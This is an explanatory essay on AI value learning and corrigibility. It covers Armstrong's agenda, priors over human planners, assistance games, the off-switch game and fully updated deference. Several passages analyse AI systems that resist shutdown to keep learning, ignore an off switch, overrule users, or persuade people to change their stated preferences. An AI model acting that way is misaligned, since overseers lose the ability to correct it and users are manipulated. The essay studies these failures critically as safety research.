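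*Meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, adjust these weights. For example, "I want to be more generous" raises the weight of generous wishes. This lets considered judgements count against impulses, but a vague meta-preference need not outweigh a strong desire. Some meta-preferences concern the procedure itself, such as a wish for simpler values. *Toy model #6* treats rationality as one way people settle conflicts between their preferences. Finally, people check the finished function for disasters that the procedure failed to exclude.

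Armstrong wants the process to end with a utility function because he expects other kinds of preference to drift, or to lose value through inconsistency, until they resemble one. He doesn't ask for a *reflective equilibrium*, in which someone revises their preferences until they are all consistent. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he pointed out that a person with no preferences is already in equilibrium, so pushing for consistency risks discarding things people care about. When he published the agenda, he gave it at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI.

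### The cyclist's wish

The effect of "I wish I weren't afraid of dogs" depends on how much the programmers trust it. If they assume that it is true, it excludes every explanation in which the cyclist is content with her detours, including the one in which she dislikes dogs and plans perfectly. If they instead assume that such a statement is 100 times as likely to come from someone with an unwanted fear as from someone without one, and the programming language favours the dislike explanation by 1,024 to 1, the learner will still favour that explanation by about 10 to 1. Asking her again adds little, because if something made her misreport the first time, it will probably do so again.

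Armstrong's procedure then has to use the wish to choose a route. Suppose she counts passing a dog as six lost minutes, and a detour adds four. Her basic preferences favour the detour. Her wish lowers the weight of avoiding dogs, and if the weight falls by more than a third, the AI will send her straight home. The programmers therefore still need a rule for how far the wish should lower the weight.

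She may have this wish and still not want to ride past dogs today, because she may fully endorse avoiding terror for as long as the fear lasts. If the terror is as bad as five lost minutes, the four-minute detour is still the better route. The AI should then help her with the therapy and change the route as the fear fades. It could not have learned from her turns alone that she would welcome this help.

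### What it takes to trust a statement

Armstrong argued that training the AI on a database of known lies, so that it can deal with dishonest answers, still relies on human answers because people have to label the lies. If other people do the labelling, the AI will judge the speaker's biases by the labellers' own biases. He suggested first teaching the AI to recognise the main emotions and narratives, then letting it use them to interpret answers. He accepted that this also relies on human answers, but expected it to be more stable than letting the AI choose its own categories.

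Even an honest answer needs interpretation. Companies often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of outputs and a reward function fitted to their choices guides further training. *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares two accounts of how people make these choices. The usual account is that people shown two clips of behaviour prefer the one that contains more reward, while the alternative is that they prefer the one that departs less from the best possible behaviour. The speaker's team found that the alternative described people's choices better and led to more accurate reward functions.

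Suppose the cyclist watches two three-minute clips, one of a hard climb on the only road home and one of an easy ride in the wrong direction, and prefers the climb. A learner that uses the first account may conclude that she likes hills. On the second account, she is approving a correct decision.

Armstrong and Mindermann noted that people's judgements of themselves also change with the order of the questions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that people partly construct their preferences when asked, in which case there may be no earlier answer to recover. Armstrong regarded contradictory, changeable and manipulable values as fairly manageable, and underdefined ones as the hard problem. For example, when a dubious politician wins an election and starts to govern harshly, people can treat it as tyranny to resist or as ordinary democracy to endure. Many have no preference about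 that exact case because they have never considered it.

An AI that acts on what people say may also gain by changing what they say. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI that maximises an inferred reward function has a reason to take control of anyone who pursues it imperfectly. For example, if the cyclist only wants to get home, the AI gains by overriding her three detours. If the AI instead learns its goal from what she says, it can do even better by persuading her to say she wants something easy. The agenda tries to prevent this by using her preferences at one moment and removing the AI's incentive to influence the answers. But Armstrong also expected people to reject any list that a machine presented as their true preferences, and he suggested that an AI with a safe enough list might subtly steer them towards it. One reader thought people would trust the AI less if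 they discovered this.

To rely on the cyclist's wish, the programmers must assume that she knows about her fear, has no reason to mislead this listener, did not get the idea from the question, and is entitled to overrule her flinch. These assumptions are a prior over the part of her planner that turns what she wants into words. They are weaker than a prior over the whole planner because they cover less of her behaviour. Once the learner takes her account of what she wanted on some rides as true, it can infer how she errs on the others, much as Shah and colleagues' network did when it knew the true rewards for some tasks.

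These reports can also be partly tested. An experimenter can check whether she correctly predicts how long a ride will take or which way she will turn tomorrow. If she does well, it is reasonable to put more trust in her description of her fear. But checks like these don't show that her considered wish should outrank her impulse.

### Language models as a source of the prior

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that the agenda relies too much on hand-designed parts. In image recognition, large models with plenty of computing power eventually beat systems built from hand-chosen features, and the post argues that something similar will probably happen in value learning. It also suggests that most of the difficulty probably lies in steps the agenda passes over quickly, such as extracting the mental model behind a preference, and that people's views about how to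 combine their preferences are probably not safe to follow.

Language models now offer a way to learn these assumptions. They train on a vast amount of writing in which people confess, make excuses, diagnose one another and express regret. Training may therefore give them something close to a human theory of mind, which somebody would otherwise have to write as code.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability is the continuation's length in bits in a code based on the model. Suppose a model is given a text about the cyclist's rides and her appointment with the therapist, and assigns a probability of 0.9 to "she has a fear she wants to lose" and 0.05 to "she prefers roads without dogs". The first description is then 18 times as probable as the second, and their lengths are 0.15 and 4.3 bits. The model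 would probably assign almost no probability to the explanation that she wants to stay away from home and fails at 17 forks, because people hardly ever explain a ride that way.

This solves the problem only if a model can predict what people would call a wish or a mistake, these judgements extend correctly to new situations, and an AI will act on them.

Testing the prediction claim requires cases on which people agree to different degrees. Nearly everyone calls anchoring a bias, but the judges in Evans and colleagues' hardest case split 54 to 46. Suppose a test has 80 cases with 95% agreement and 20 with 54%. A model that always gives the majority answer would score 86.8%, and one that instead tosses a coin on the 20 contested cases would average 86%. The overall score would therefore show almost nothing about performance on the cases where the prior matters most. People's answers also depend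 on the order of the questions, and a good predictor would reproduce this, so the programmers would still have to choose an order.

### Extending judgements to new situations

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the second difficulty the *value generalisation problem*. People care about many things that they never get a chance to show. He has never met the cousin of the French president, Emmanuel Macron, but he is confident that this cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. Statistical prediction works for some tastes, as when Spotify recommends a band to a listener who has never heard it. He expects it to fail for highly personal situations and for events without precedent.

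His solution is to infer values from other values. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, a learner should conclude that she wants to avoid flu, and then predict what else she would do to avoid it. A utility function that merely gives vaccination a high score loses the reason for it. He proposes to calculate the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake. Each Impact term is the difference o makes to the expected value of something else she cares about.

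Suppose the cyclist's six-minute penalty for passing a dog comes entirely from the risk of a bite, so that r is zero. A learner can then predict that she would go up to 12 minutes out of her way to avoid a goose that is twice as likely to give her an equally bad bite, and that she would ride straight past a dog she knew to be chained. If she instead expects no bites and r is −6, she would go just as far out of her way to avoid a chained dog, and the learner can't predict what she would do about a goose.

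The paper's argument is philosophical and it reports no experiment, so it gives no figure for how often a language model or any other system succeeds at such inferences. But it does show that a learner can extend values to new cases without a separate example of each. De Font-Reaulx thinks neuroscience strongly supports the idea that the brain computes expected value in a common currency. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, however, stresses that some values are incommensurable, and no common currency could capture those.

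The method also starts from values that the learner has already inferred correctly. It doesn't distinguish between a dislike and a phobia when either could give an r of −6. De Font-Reaulx leaves open a similar question about someone who values smoking only because he falsely believes it is nearly harmless. The question is whether an AI should help him smoke or should act on what he would want if he knew the facts.

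The discussion below *Some Comments* separates three things that people mean by generalising well. The first is predicting answers to more questions of the same kind. The second is answering questions of a new kind. For example, a learner that has seen the numbers 0 to 20 in binary may manage 21 (10101), but 33 (100001) needs a sixth digit, which never occurred in training. The third is giving better answers than the people who supplied the examples, as when an AI learns from human players to beat them at Atari games.

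Value learning needs this last kind, because people are sometimes wrong about what counts as a mistake. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. A model that had perfectly learned the psychiatric writing of 1960 would have treated gay people's desires as errors to correct. To improve on its training text, a model needs some basis for deciding which judgements in it are wrong. This is the original problem again, applied to judgements instead of turns on a road.

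### A prior that nobody can write down

The most optimistic participant in that discussion thought that no special problem remained, and argued that a traveller can learn what foreigners value by making an honest effort, even though people's brains differ. Any very capable AI will have to generalise well anyway, and labelling a photograph already tells a machine how people want it to sort things. Where several generalisations fit, the system could invent examples for which they give different answers and ask people about those. It might ask the cyclist whether she would take a pill that removed her fear.

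The post's author replied that people cannot reliably say what they value through a text channel, especially about remote situations in which they have had little time to think or want to protect their self-image. He also argued that the examples never determine how to extend them, so the model and the training procedure have to supply that information. His post had warned that a system trained only to predict the world would drift towards concepts more detailed than human ones, and would then extend human values differently. This worry seems weaker for a model that predicts text, because the text already uses human concepts. But such a model learns how people write about wishes and mistakes, including what they leave out or get wrong.

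The optimistic view is persuasive for ordinary cases. The probabilities a language model gives to the fear and the dislike depend on what people have written about fear, dogs and therapy, which is far more relevant than the choice of programming language that a simplicity prior depends on. A language model is also more practical because it can produce a probability for any description in seconds, whereas no program can calculate description length exactly in general.

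But a model that can predict these judgements need not act on them. Programmers can make an AI choose the plans that the model rates highest, but then the model's rare errors matter much more. Programmers can state a simplicity prior in one line and prove theorems about it, as Armstrong and Mindermann did. A language model's prior is spread over billions of numbers, so they can only test it case by case. If 1,000 randomly chosen cases reveal no error, they can be 95% confident that the error rate for cases of that kind is below about 0.3%. The model could still misjudge nearly 3,000 of a million such plans, and an AI that compares them all will favour those that the model rates too highly.

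## Whether an uncertain AI can do with a worse prior

An AI that compares a million plans is most dangerous when its scores for them are wrong and it treats them as certain. The AI researcher Stuart Russell proposes that an AI should stay uncertain about what a person wants and keep learning from that person while it helps. If this uncertainty made the AI accept correction, a less accurate prior might be good enough.

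### Why an uncertain AI asks first

The formal version is an *assistance game*. A person and an AI act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that stands for what she wants. She knows θ, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it and updates that distribution as it watches her. The update depends on both the action the AI saw and the whole policy it assumes she follows, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, so the AI still needs a planner.

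*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest case, in which the AI can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person approve or stop it. The paper proves that if the person approves exactly those plans that are good for her, proposing is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

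In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example of Russell's. An AI is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the AI asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

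The benefit of asking shrinks as the AI becomes more confident. Neth also allows for wrong answers, because the AI may mishear Alice or she may deceive herself. The table's last column gives the rate of wrong answers above which the AI does better by booking without asking. The first two beliefs are from Neth's paper, and the third continues the series.

| Value of the booking, as the AI sees it | Book at once | Ask, if Alice never errs | Highest tolerable error rate |
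|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

An AI that has learned a lot will therefore overrule Alice if it thinks she makes even rare mistakes. Neth concludes that the designers still have to worry about the prior, although the AI's uncertainty was meant to spare them from specifying her goals correctly.

Keeping the AI artificially unsure does not make up for a worse prior. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but help less, and this loss of usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

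They also derived a formula for the benefit of asking when the AI's belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

benefit = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(she overrules the AI's best guess)

The slope is how quickly the cyclist's chance of approving a plan rises as the plan gets better for her. Suppose the AI proposes to take her past a dog, and believes that she refuses such plans out of a fear unrelated to their value to her. The slope is then zero, so asking her cannot help. If the AI believes that she refuses only when the plan is bad for her, there is no harm in asking. Whether the AI listens to her refusal therefore depends on its prior over planners.

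### When the AI has nothing left to learn

The forum post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* notes that uncertainty about a utility function matters only while there is still information to gain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI built an objection on this, which they call the problem of *fully updated deference*.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI with three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes to switch it off, which rules out the first theory. The other two are equally likely, so if the AI guesses between them, it can expect to achieve half of the best possible result. If people on their own would achieve more than half, as judged by the true theory, the AI should let itself be switched off rather than guess.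 But it can do better than either by staying on, finding out which theory is true, and then pursuing that goal. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

None of the three theories describes what people want, so more learning leads the AI to a wrong goal. Russell replied that this could happen only if the prior gave every other goal a probability of zero. He argued that an AI that started from a weak prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He added that even if an error in the AI's goal made people lose 0.1% of the attainable utility, the AI would still do far better for them than they could do unaided. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected the average of the remaining goals to be far from human values under any rule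 that anyone can currently state.

Russell is right that a broad prior would avoid the paperclips, but the true explanation can still lose when its prior probability is above zero. If a person's dislike of dogs and an unwanted fear of them predict the same behaviour, and the prior favours the dislike by 1,024 to 1, those odds will never change. The AI stays slightly unsure forever, but its uncertainty no longer affects what it does. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, an agent that cannot learn more about its reward function acts just as it would if it were sure of the average one. If passing a dog counts as six lost minutes under the first explanation and none under the second, the average is 5.99 minutes, so the AI will keep making four-minute detours to avoid dogs. If she switched it off in protest, the AI would learn nothing about which explanation is right, because both predict that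 she would do so.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how a single programming error can have the same effect. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.) In his example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. One AI in ten has a sign error that makes it evaluate the −50 as +54, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. This loses 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the gains from the other games can offset. Adding an off switch makes no difference if the AI is free to ignore it.

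If the programmers make the AI obey the switch unconditionally, the human can earn 0.9 on average by ordering the safe action and switching off any AI that disobeys. This protection fails if the faulty AI can reach its goal by a path where nobody can switch it off. Carey argues for systems that accept shutdown as long as one small, verified module works, even if the prior is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly proposes separate rewards in a strict order, so that safety rewards restrict the AI's actions before it considers its task. This relies less on the prior over human goals, but someone has to specify the safety rewards correctly.

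### Setting the prior aside

In 2022 Ivan Vendrov argued that fully updated deference was a weak objection to Russell's approach. He pointed out that the standard example gives the true utility function a probability of zero, which every advocate of the approach would regard as a mistake. Once the true function has a nonzero probability, an AI that believes a shutdown would be bad for people is either right, in which case it should stay on, or making the kind of error that more capable AIs make less often.

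Vendrov treated the choice of prior as a separate problem. He thought it was easy to solve in the abstract by using a Solomonoff prior over programs, although an AI reasoning with such a prior might be intractably difficult to build. A commenter asked what inputs and outputs these programs would have, and how camera images or memories could make one program more probable than another.

A program that outputs utilities predicts no observations until it is paired with a planner, so no observation can count against it before then. A prior over pairs of utility functions and planners also gives substantial weight to Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs. Including the true utility function in the prior therefore does not ensure that the AI will find it. Another reader objected that the AI judges what counts as a mistake partly by its rule for learning values, so becoming more capable would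 not correct an error in that rule.

Christiano replied that uncertainty about utilities doesn't make an AI correctable once it has updated on all the evidence. Someone still has to write down a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of unlimited data, which is the easy goal inference problem again. He said many researchers want correctable AI because they expect the prior to be wrong, or human values to be unidentifiable from the available data, so an argument that sets the prior aside doesn't address their concern. He was less worried that an AI would kill everyone because it was uncertain about what humans want, since it is obvious that people oppose that.

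Christiano also reported a conversation in which Russell accepted that the problem may be hard in the limit. Russell thought that cognitive science might keep pace with AI, so that at each stage people would have a prior good enough for the systems they were using. Christiano found this mostly plausible as a brief stopgap, or if AI did much of the cognitive science. Vendrov largely agreed, and thought that even a temporary solution could provide valuable time.

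Russell's plan requires people to replace the prior whenever the science improves. The argument for fully updated deference implies that a capable AI with the old prior would have a reason to prevent this, because its successor would pursue a different goal. The plan therefore also needs AIs too weak to resist, or a way to replace the prior without their consent.

### Assistance games in Minecraft

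Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person sees a transparent blueprint of the house. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each incorrect change.

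The algorithm extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Its network also learns to predict the blueprint and the person's next action, so the algorithm can plan without being given the goal.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human builder. They recorded five people over 18 building sessions and tested how well each model predicted people's actions and how quickly it built houses on its own. The table shows four of the models.

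| Human model | Prediction error | Share of house finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate noisy rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planning with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models that assumed near-optimal choices built much too fast and predicted people badly. Models that imitated people predicted individual actions best, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues used a combination of the two approaches to train their final assistant.

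In tests with that human model, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built 3% and saved four actions. Real participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, after a person broke one block of a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the others.

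The results show that an AI can plan under uncertainty about an enormous number of goals, and that a small amount of human data can greatly improve the planner. They don't show that an AI could manage with a wrong prior over goals. The training and test houses were different, but they came from the same dataset, so the prior was right by design. The experimenters also knew what each builder was supposed to want. If a participant had preferred a lower roof than the one in the blueprint, building it would have counted as a mistake.

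Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with a large collection of written tasks as the possible goals and another language model as the user. The prior would then consist of that collection and the simulated user's habits. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to language-model assistants that can ask clarifying questions. To make the tests more realistic, the assistant's internal model of the user differs from the simulated user. This mismatch is a useful check on small errors in the planner, but the programmers still know the simulated user's intent.

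*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the two players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policy would have earned. The paper also proves that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction. It supplies an algorithm for the human as well as the assistant, so applying the guarantee to real people requires an assumption about how they behave.

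### Good enough under every prior in a class

An AI could look for a plan that does acceptably under every prior in some class, instead of committing to one prior. Jessica Taylor suggested this as a more conservative approach to goal inference, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest looking for AI policies that are robust to a class of human policies.

Suppose the class contains two explanations of the cyclist's detours. Either she only wants to get home, or she also considers passing a dog as bad as losing six minutes. The table shows the benefit to her, in minutes, compared with the detour she would make on her own.

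| Plan at a fork with a dog | She only wants to get home | She dislikes passing dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0 | 0 |
| Straight past | +4 | −2 |

An AI that maximises the worst-case result takes the detour. At a fork without a dog, the homeward branch is better under both explanations, so the AI can correct her occasional mistakes. It doesn't need to know how likely each explanation is, so the prior can supply less information.

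The programmers still have to choose the class. If it includes the greedy pair, under which she wanted every turn she took, any correction counts as a loss and the AI can only copy her. If it includes both a reward function and its negative, every change that helps under one hurts under the other. A class broad enough to guarantee that it contains the truth may therefore leave the AI unable to improve on anything she does.

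The programmers must also decide what counts as acceptable. An AI that minimises the largest regret, instead of maximising the worst result, rides straight past the dog, because its largest possible regret is then two minutes, compared with four for the detour. To compare these figures, the AI has to put both explanations on a common scale, and her behaviour doesn't determine that scale.

### Learning only narrow preferences

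In *narrow value learning*, an AI tries to learn the limited, instrumental things a person wants, such as reaching the bakery before it closes, without working out everything she ultimately cares about. Those things can include being able to understand, correct and switch off the AI. Christiano thought it plausible that narrow learning would work well enough for an AI to learn that people want to stay in control. The AI would then keep the off switch working because she wants it to work, so fully updated deference might matter less.

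A narrow learner would steer the cyclist around the dogs today and leave her free to choose another route tomorrow. If it were wrong about her fear, the detour would not be permanent. A simple error model is also more plausible for such a small task.

The learner still has to decide which wishes to serve and how far they extend. Her wish to avoid the dog today and her wish for help with the phobia are both narrow. The learner must also recognise when she is trying to correct it and when she has pressed the wrong button. Kosoy thought that optimising people's short-term instrumental preferences was very dangerous because people are unreliable, but that it might be acceptable for a limited period as a defence against unaligned AI.

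*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains coding assistants to increase a person's *empowerment*, her ability to bring about the changes she wants, instead of inferring a reward. In tests with a simulated programmer, this raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over an assistant trained on examples. The method needs no human ratings, but it assumes that more control over the chosen environment is good for the person. The cyclist gains control if the AI makes both branches safe and lets her choose. If she asks the AI to choose, it needs to know more about what she wants.

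### Using the person's own beliefs

Value learning normally takes a person's utilities and combines them with the AI's beliefs, which are supposed to be better. In *Policy Alignment*, Abram Demski of MIRI proposes to use her beliefs as well. If the AI has observed e, the two methods choose the action a that maximises

value learning: E_AI [U | the AI does a, e]

policy alignment: E_person [U | the AI does a when it has observed e]

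where E is an average over what might happen, according to the beliefs of the AI or the person.

Demski's reason is that an AI cannot fully separate a person's beliefs from their utilities by observing their choices, as Kosoy also pointed out. Policy alignment requires only the combination of the two, which determines what the person would want the AI to do.

Suppose the AI sees that a dog is chained. A cyclist who fears only bites and trusts the AI's eyesight would want it to ride straight past. If she doesn't trust its eyesight, she would want it to take a detour, and it should do so even if it is sure the dog is chained. The AI can use her beliefs without ignoring what it has learned, because she can have beliefs about when the AI is reliable.

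The methods differ most when the AI is confident in a plan that people expect to end badly, and there is no time to test who is right. A value learner carries out the plan, while a policy-aligned AI does not. One commenter objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner, not knowing this, would prefer that it didn't. Demski answered that he would want an AI to do this only if he had reason to trust its beliefs about lotteries.

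Policy alignment removes one separation that value learning has to make, but the AI still has to separate errors from the rest of a person's beliefs. Demski accepts that human beliefs are probably incoherent, so the AI would have to decide which parts of them are irrational, just as a value learner does with wants. If the cyclist says she knows the dog is chained but still expects something terrible to happen, the AI has to decide whether to use that expectation.
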